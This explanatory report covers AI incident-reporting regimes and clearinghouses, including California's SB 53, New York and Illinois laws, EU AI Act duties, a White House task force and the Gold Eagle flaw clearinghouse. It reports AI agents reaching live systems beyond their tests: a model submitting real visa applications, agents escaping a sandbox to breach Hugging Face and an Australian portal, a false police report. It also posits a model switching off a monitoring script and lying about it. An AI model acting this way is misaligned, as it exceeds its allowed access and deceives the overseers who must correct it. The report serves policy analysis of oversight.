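# Government clearinghouses for AI incident and evaluation reports, and whether they can avoid directing developers

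## What is a government clearinghouse for AI reports?

A government clearinghouse for AI reports is a public body that collects accounts of AI failures and results of AI tests from many sources, checks them, combines related ones, and shares what it learns with people who can use it. NASA, the American space agency, has run something similar for aviation since 1975, a confidential reporting system for aviation workers, as Wei and Heim (2025) recount in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Arrangements for AI are newer and patchier. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) asked Congress to set up a voluntary national hub where developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI failures could report them to the federal government. Nearly two years later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that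 companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### From one developer's desk to another's

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model in one of its tests had sent real visa applications to the United States government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it a total of 20 times in May and August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself.

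For the engineers who ran the test, this is a fault in their own set-up. The detail useful to others is that when a mock website breaks and the model still has internet access, it may carry on with the real site. An engineer at a second company that tests models on mock forms could read a two-line notice about this, check whether the company's test machines can reach live sites, and search the logs for unintended submissions. The notice would not need to name Anthropic, but someone would have to write it and decide who gets it, and the second engineer would have to trust it enough to spend a day looking.

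Something like this happened in the summer of 2026 without a clearinghouse. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once the case was known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. OpenAI searched its own records and found another incident in August: an agent had got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10 by e-mailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times article *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

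News of one failure therefore helped people find others, but it spread as a public scandal and later than it should have. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, the AI firms, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators.

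### Incidents, near misses, flaws and evaluation reports

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Wei and Heim list a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, as with the visa applications. A flaw is a weakness in a system that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) that a researcher has found but nobody has used to do damage. An evaluation report records a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including the method. For example, it might state how often a model managed to break into a practice network, with which tools and in how many attempts.

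Wei and Heim further divide flaws into hazards and situations. A hazard is a dangerous condition or capability inside a system, and it becomes a situation once the system is in an environment where it could do harm. A model with a dangerous skill is a hazard in the laboratory and a situation after public release. Collecting reports on both incidents and flaws involves different sources. Users, victims and bystanders can notice an incident by its effects, but flaws come to light only when someone looks for them, usually through testing. A clearinghouse that collects only incident reports will learn of problems late, while one that collects only test results will miss whatever the testers did not think of.

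Products from different companies can also share the same flaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that California's governor requested, notes that jailbreaks of one language model often work on models from other companies. If an outside tester tells only the model's developer about a flaw, the other companies that need to know are not told, and the report calls for a way to send them such findings.

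Near misses are worth collecting mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of the safety incidents that staff reported had caused major harm, and 82% had caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. If they do, a clearinghouse that collects only reports of serious harm would miss most of the evidence.

Yet many official definitions require harm to have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has drafted a common reporting framework, defines an AI incident by harm that has occurred. The European Union's AI Act mostly does the same for its narrower category of "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also accepts near harm. The visa case would qualify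 for the database but probably wouldn't meet the OECD or EU definitions. Legal thresholds can be higher still. GovAI notes that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold for compulsory reporting.

### What a recipient can do with a report

A public body that has a report on its desk can do more or less with it. In order of growing intervention, and with the visa case as the example, its possible tasks are these:

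1. Receive the report and keep it.
2. Check it, for instance by asking the State Department whether its records match Anthropic's account.
3. Remove duplicates, since the company, the department and a journalist may all describe the same event.
4. Combine it with reports of different events that share a cause, such as other tests in which a model strayed onto the live internet.
5. Circulate the result, usually after de-identification, which means taking out names and details that would reveal who reported or whose system it was.
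6. Interpret it: broken practice pages are a common route to real websites.
7. Recommend a response: cut test machines off from live government sites.
8. Require that response, with a penalty for developers who refuse.

The middle items on this list are more than clerical work. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 separate incidents in September 2023, so a reader who counted each report as an incident would have overstated the number of incidents about fivefold. Checking reports also takes time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told journalists that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear of an incident and others want to know at once. A clearinghouse faces the same choice between thorough checking and early warning when it passes a report on.

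A government clearinghouse for AI reports is a body that receives, checks, combines and circulates them. It may also interpret the reports and recommend actions, but unlike a regulator, it does not require developers to act. Developers remain legally free to read its advice and do something else. This distinction is less clear in practice, because advice from an office that could fine a developer, or whose superiors buy the developer's products, may leave little real freedom. The point at which information becomes pressure is a separate question.

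A law can require developers to submit reports without directing them, as long as it leaves them free to decide what to do about safety. Bommasani and colleagues describe such reporting systems as a starting point for regulation that need not subject companies to further requirements. Reporting is still a burden on developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, objected in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping requirements for a federal database would be cumbersome for developers and lead to the collection of unnecessary information.

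### How a clearinghouse differs from its neighbours

Public debate tends to confuse clearinghouses with several other bodies that handle the same reports. In October 2026, for example, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, had 120 days to write recommendations, and one of its priorities was a process for companies to report incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, described government as "the cop on the beat". In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he recalled telling Anthropic, after the visa case, to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Collecting reports is a clearinghouse's job, but an official who tells the reporting company what it must do is acting as a regulator, whatever the task force's formal powers.

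An accident investigator examines one event in depth. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, looks for causes and has no regulatory authority. Wei and Heim count this among the reasons companies cooperate with it. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency of this type for AI. A clearinghouse covers many events and can seldom examine any of them in depth, so it depends on others to find the root causes, and often no one does this at present. GovAI observes that the inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in were voluntary and limited in scope, and that they left important questions unanswered.

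Standards bodies write the common terms, forms and methods, and can do so without seeing any actual reports. The OECD's reporting framework is one example. A clearinghouse uses these standards because reports that use different words for the same thing are hard to combine.

An industry exchange circulates information among companies. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Its exchange covers vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which runs one way, typically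 from a company to an authority. A government clearinghouse does both, taking in reports and sending out information. The slides also warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, which is a hazard for any body that combines the two.

Public databases kept by volunteers lack official standing and rely largely on the press. Members of the public send media reports to the AI Incident Database, where editors, some of them volunteers, review and index the reports. A near miss inside a company gets in only if the company or a reporter makes it public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers the existing non-governmental and international collections better suited to public accountability than to government use. The database's founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had expected companies and governments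 to collect and share incident data alongside the volunteers, but that after eight years of work this has not happened in the way he hoped.

### Learning and holding someone responsible

Reporting serves two purposes, learning and accountability. People who build and run systems learn what went wrong elsewhere and make changes to prevent it from happening again. Accountability means holding someone responsible for past harm through penalties or compulsory correction, and thereby deterring others.

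One system could in principle do both, but Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, conclude that such systems are rare because the two purposes require conflicting designs. Learning requires candid detail from the people who made the mistake, and they will hold back if the recipient of the report can fine them. Systems run by non-regulators are therefore mostly non-punitive, and reporters may trust them more. McGregor describes the same conflict inside AI companies. A civil claim for damages needs proof of harm, so a claimant's lawyers would ask a court to make the company hand over any frank internal record of how its product caused harm. This gives the company best placed to explain a failure a strong reason not to write the explanation down.

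Accountability can have practical benefits, as learning does. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice. A clearinghouse that does not punish gives up that deterrent, so its warnings have to be good enough to make up for the loss.

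### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems along seven dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the visa case.

| Dimension | Options | The visa report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Both, uneasily |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments at various levels | A company to the federal government |
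| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety, with a security side |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Near miss |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary; mandatory | Apparently voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open (all who get the information know the reporter); confidential (only some trusted parties do); anonymous (nobody else does) | Open |
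| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; disclosure to the public or those affected; audit; regulatory action | A demand to repair and prevent |

The last row fits the scheme badly, because the scheme has categories for information and for sanctions but no obvious one for an official's demand. Regulatory action, in Wei and Heim's sense, means that the developer could suffer a negative consequence, such as a fine, as a direct result of the report. Clayton's demand, in his account, came without a stated penalty, but it was plainly more than sharing or disclosure.

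Much of the earlier writing omitted this part of the design. When Wei and Heim coded 30 articles and papers on AI incident reporting, most of them from before 2024, only three addressed all seven dimensions. Fourteen did not discuss what should happen after a report arrived, and 18 did not address whether reporting should be mandatory. Their own framework is also limited, because its case studies are American and they did not assess whether incident reporting is worthwhile for AI.

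It is therefore an open question whether any government clearinghouse can avoid directing developers, which here means using legal orders, threats or conditional benefits to change how they handle safety, and whether it would still be useful if it did. The first depends on the body's powers and who backs it. The second depends on whether developers will send candid reports to a body that cannot compel changes, and whether other developers will act on notices they are free to ignore. The summer of 2026 offers some encouragement, since people looked for similar failures once they knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face is a well-known company, and the whole industry was watching. A short notice about a practice form that failed to load would be a harder test of whether developers respond.

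## Who must report AI incidents, to whom, and what can the recipient do?

As of early December 2026, California has the only state law in effect that requires frontier AI developers to report incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union already requires reports about the most capable general-purpose models, but it has postponed a second reporting duty that covers AI in sensitive settings such as hiring. In October a White House task force told AI companies that reporting is compulsory, though press accounts of its statement mention no law requiring it.

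The American state laws share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, got its final form on March 27, 2026, when the governor signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting rules are in the amending bill introduced that January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* dates its adoption to July 6, 2026. Side by side with the two European duties, the main terms are these:

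| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Little effect before December 2027 | August 2025 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
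| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office |
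| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| What the recipient may publish | Anonymised, aggregated yearly report, from 2027 | The same, plus safety information and proposed changes to the law, from 2028 | As in New York, first by January 1, 2029 | No yearly incident summary required | No yearly incident summary required |
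| Powers over the developer | None over safety practice; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Can write rules and fine for missing registration; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Agency can fine for missing registration; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall | Can request safety measures or a recall, and fine |

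### What counts as a critical safety incident

The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which in SB 53 means any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
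- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's bill uses the same definition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before enactment. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

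This reporting requirement is narrow. A thief who had copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anybody would not trigger a report. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* describes two incidents disclosed by Anthropic that would not trigger one either. In one, a model sent false visa applications, and in the other, a Claude model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police.

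Deception of the developer is the only kind of reportable incident that does not require harm, so a near miss must involve such deception to be reportable. Developers look for deception mainly with tests built to provoke it, and the law excludes what those tests find. A developer would still have to report deception that occurred during a test of something else, such as the model's hacking skill, if it showed materially greater catastrophic risk. But the developer makes that judgment first, and no outsider learns of the cases it decides fall short.

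SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition of the same term, which also counts property damage from stolen weights. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not change what companies must report.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a frontier model and fail to report an incident without facing a civil penalty.

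The European definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers one person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system that contributed to a single patient's death could qualify in Europe, while California would also require that the system be a frontier model and that the incident involve either a loss of control or a catastrophe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules generally cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law.

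### What a report contains and how soon it arrives

A California developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. A company could argue that it has not discovered such an incident until it decides that the event meets the definition, which might take weeks of investigation. This argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

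All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent, but they send that warning to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. The office that collects incident reports may therefore learn of the most urgent cases later than other authorities do. This makes sense in an emergency, because the warning should go to someone who can send help.

The California form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Suppose a model had switched off a monitoring script and told its overseers that the script was still running. The developer would have to report that this happened and when, but not how the model got permission to switch the script off, which an engineer at another company would most want to know. A developer that learns more later "may"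 file an amended report.

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, asks for far more than California does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. They must also update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It would be much easier to write a useful warning from these reports than from California's four items.

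The state laws also require something close to evaluation reports. Large developers must send the recipient a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. An official could learn from these summaries about a dangerous capability before it caused an incident. In California, though, only staff who specifically need the information may see them, and the yearly report the law requires covers only incidents. The Office of Emergency Services could receive similar warnings from four companies in one quarter and have no duty to combine them or tell anyone.

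### Who else may read the reports

The public cannot obtain incident reports through a records request in any of the three states, but officials can share them more freely. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. In Illinois, developers file directly with the Attorney General.

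None of these lists includes other developers. SB 53's stated reason for prompt reporting is that public authorities should know about emerging risks and be able to respond. The scheme does not expressly provide for passing one developer's warning to others, the basic service of a clearinghouse, beyond whatever the yearly summary contains.

The reporting provisions also lack a safe harbour, a promise not to use a report against whoever made it. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can sue them for penalties if they do not follow it, as well as if they fail to report an incident. A candid incident report could show that a company had ignored its own framework. A lawyer who reviewed the report before filing would notice this, and could keep the report brief because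 it needs only four short items.

### California's yearly summary

The yearly report is the part of SB 53 closest to what a pure clearinghouse would do. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last one. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may not include anything in the yearly report that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

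California's first summary could appear later in 2027 without obviously breaking the law, because the duty under SB 53 begins on January 1, 2027, whereas Illinois must produce its first report "by" January 1, 2029. SB 53 also does not expressly require the state to post the summary online, although a report to a legislature would normally become public.

In August 2026, during the law's first months, Cal OES's page for it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offered a confidential portal for developers and the public but gave no count of reports received and linked to no findings. The portal had plausibly received no reports, since even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold.

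A small number of incidents would make the summary hard to write. Aggregation works best with many similar cases, but SB 53 requires reports only of rare and extreme ones, and few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations. If the Office reviewed two incidents in a year, removing the companies' names would do little to hide them, because the industry and the press would guess who they were. The Office could protect the companies by leaving out detail, but the summary might then contain little more than the number of incidents.

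Yearly summaries also come too late to warn engineers. An incident that a developer reported in February 2027 might first appear in a summary in 2028, when the models would probably have changed. Legislators can still use a yearly count to see whether any incidents are being reported under the law.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what gets reported to the Office.

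The Office might also stop receiving reports. It may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require it to send reports to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send its office a copy of whatever they submit to the federal government, which seems the better design for a body that has to produce statistics.

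### The European Union and China

The EU has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act binds companies that supply high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. They must report to the national authority that polices products on the market within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

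Under Article 55, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These companies are the closest equivalent to what American laws call frontier developers. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Code of Practice sets detailed deadlines for companies that sign it.

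The European recipients are regulators with power over products. A national authority that receives an Article 73 report must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include withdrawing or recalling the system. Any root-cause analysis from the developer of a general-purpose model goes to an office of the European Commission, and the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

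China links reporting to correction even more closely. Article 14 of its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires a provider that finds unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. Both sets of rules serve regulators who supervise the services, and sharing lessons with other developers is at most a side effect.

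### The White House demand

The American federal position rests on a statement the Super Intelligence Force made after Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026. It declared that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage are "not optional" and called them a critical national security duty. According to RMF24, every company that develops AI must immediately report any security breach and take firm corrective action, and the administration would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. Jay Clayton, the Force's head and director of national intelligence, demanded that Anthropic immediately be fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public.

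On paper, this is far broader than any of the state laws. It has no size threshold and no minimum harm, so it covers the visa applications. It requires repairs as well as reports.

The demand has no visible legal support. RMF24 notes that the statement sets no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it gives no means of checking compliance. The UA.News article relays the news agency Anadolu's account of reporting by Axios. Neither article mentions a statute. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on October 17 that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that companies did not already have a legal duty to report. He also presented the approach as building on the voluntary White House accord that leading companies signed in September.

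Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, told CNBC on October 12 that existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws form part of the framework for holding developers to account, MeriTalk reported. He also suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Liability law can make a company pay for harm, but it does not generally require the company to tell the government about a near miss.

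A company would still be unwise to dismiss the statement. On June 12 the federal government used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock, a legal researcher, calls the powers behind such action potentially questionable and objects that the company had no due process. The episode had nothing to do with failure to report, but it showed developers that an administration can shut off a product even without an AI statute. They will remember that when an official from the same administration tells them something is not optional.

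The Force, created on October 4, must make its recommendations to the president by about February 1, 2027. It could propose making the demand law, replacing it with something voluntary, or leaving it unchanged.

### Bills and reviews in progress

At least two proposals in Congress would give federal reporting a legal basis. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which cites Reuters' reporting, developers would have seven days after discovering a dangerous incident to notify the Department of Commerce. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

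Moran's list of reportable events is better suited to early warning than California's. It includes models that try to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine their operators' control, along with unauthorised access to model weights and incidents involving potential chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats. In the published description, all of these are reportable even if nobody has been injured. The bill would require stolen weights to be reported to the federal government within a week, whereas California would not require a report until someone was hurt. Moran has deliberately kept the bill small because he believes a separate reporting bill has a better chance of bipartisan support than a large AI package.

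Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the large package, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a discussion draft when Bullock analysed it in July. Section 111 would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish safety frameworks, on terms similar to those in the state laws. It would also let the Department of Commerce set rules for the form and minimum quality of what companies publish. The draft would move the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, out of NIST, which is not a regulator, and put it in charge of these requirements and a new system of outside audits.

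Bullock favours this part of the draft because he thinks state governments lack the expertise and the federal government should start building it before a crisis. He cites xAI as an example of what a light law permits. In his view, the company complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. A regulator that could set minimum standards might prevent that. He still opposes the draft as written because it would override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" AI model development, and he expects courts to apply that phrase to more than the three frontier laws.

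Under the draft, incident reports would go to CAISI instead of California's emergency office. The California office has no say over how a developer runs its models, whereas CAISI would make rules and supervise audits of whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. CAISI would probably understand the reports better. It would also have more ways to act on them, and developers would know that when writing them.

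Australia also plans a new AI safety regulator, announced by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Its government commissioned an urgent review after an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems, and has accepted all 18 recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. On incident reporting, the government has agreed to consider compulsory notification within set deadlines. This is one of six possible duties for AI companies, which also include keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use, managing serious risks and allowing independent assessments. The review also recommended considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent a model from causing harm. If all these proposals became law, a developer that reported an incident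 might be supplying evidence for a prosecution.

### Which recipients can punish, and which can demand repairs

California's Office of Emergency Services comes closest to only collecting reports. It receives and reviews them, passes them to other officials and summarises them. SB 53 gives it no power to fine a developer, demand more information or require a change to a model. However, the Attorney General, who can sue developers, may read the same reports.

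New York's office has more power of its own. It can write rules to carry out the law and may consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, which would add detail to the thin basic report. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the office to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The office itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer without one. Large developers also pay the cost of running the scheme.

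Illinois has the same registration fine, and its enforcer receives every incident report. From 2028, the state also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and recommend ways to improve compliance, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The law does not expressly require the developer to adopt the recommendations.

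Most of the penalties in the three states enforce disclosure by penalizing developers that stay silent or make false statements. The fine for breaking the company's own framework is the only one that applies to safety practice itself. The developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The fine also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since it applies only to commitments they have made.

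None of the three state recipients can order a developer to repair a model after an incident. California came close to creating such a power with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and according to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

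Among the recipients, only the European and Chinese regulators can legally require repairs. The Super Intelligence Force also demands repairs, as it did from Anthropic, but it has not shown any legal power to require them.

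## How does the US clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI work?

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, covers ordinary software such as web browsers and code libraries. It does not collect reports of AI models causing harm. It would cover a bug that an Anthropic model found in a popular browser, but not Anthropic's false visa applications. Its design is still relevant to AI incidents because it relies on voluntary reports and cannot order a private company to fix anything.

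President Trump called for the clearinghouse on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse was meant to prevent duplicate software scans, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate which ones get patched first. The White House announced its launch on July 14.

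The US built the clearinghouse because of the volume of software flaws. GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026, up from the 59,000 the same forecasters projected in February.

### The path of one flaw

Suppose a large bank's AI model finds a flaw in a free code library that hospitals and many other companies also use to read image files. The bank can report the flaw to Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run Gold Eagle, described it in August as an additional reporting channel, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

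Gold Eagle first has to confirm that the flaw is real, since AI tools also report flaws that don't exist. It then looks for duplicates. If two other companies' models found the same flaw that week, merging the reports saves the library's volunteer maintainers from answering three messages about it.

The next step is ranking. CISA already sorts flaws by urgency with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. According to CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment*, the ranking depends on whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker would gain full control or only see some information, and whether an attacker could automate the attack. These assessments can change quickly. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, agency official Jay Gazlay said in October that his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which let attackers disable a program,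 into one that let them run their own code on the machine.

A report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE, the agency's platform for coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's supplier privately first so that it can prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. In VINCE, the bank, the maintainers and a case manager can work together, and some reporters can stay anonymous. CISA eventually publishes an advisory, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows this even if no patch exists. That gives a slow supplier a strong reason to hurry, although nobody can order it to.

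The same policy keeps these reports out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which federal agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. This matters to a company deciding whether to send an unpatched flaw to a clearinghouse that the Pentagon helps run. The exemption applies to reports that CISA collects under its disclosure policy, so it may not cover a report that enters Gold Eagle but never becomes a CISA case.

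Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had hosted VINCE since 2020. A legal alert in the National Law Review (2026) argued in July that the university centre was a deliberate choice, because federally funded centres of this kind must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which helps companies trust them with secrets. On September 17, after the launch, CISA replaced VINCE for its own cases with VINCE-NT, which the agency hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The new system is meant to improve triage and make reporting easier, but it means an independent centre no longer hosts CISA's cases.

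### Who takes part, and who decides what to fix first

The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Department of War. The White House (2026) said that unnamed open-source software groups and American infrastructure companies had helped build it. Officials told reporters they would also use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. After the Fable 5 episode a month earlier, Anthropic might hesitate to turn down even a voluntary invitation.

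On paper, though, participation is voluntary at every stage, so no company has to join or report a flaw. A separate part of the order sets up voluntary testing of AI models before release.

A senior official said at the launch that a team of government and industry engineers triages the reports and works on fixes. The supplier decides whether to accept and release a fix, and each organisation that runs the software decides when to install it. Gold Eagle's ranking is therefore advisory, except where CISA uses its separate power over federal civilian agencies. As of July, the administration had not explained how the clearinghouse would set its priorities.

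The advice could still be valuable, because so few flaws matter. Gazlay said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and urged agencies to concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers have been shown to exploit. If he is right, a short, reliable list of flaws would help a hospital with two technicians more than a complete list would.

### The criticisms of August 2026

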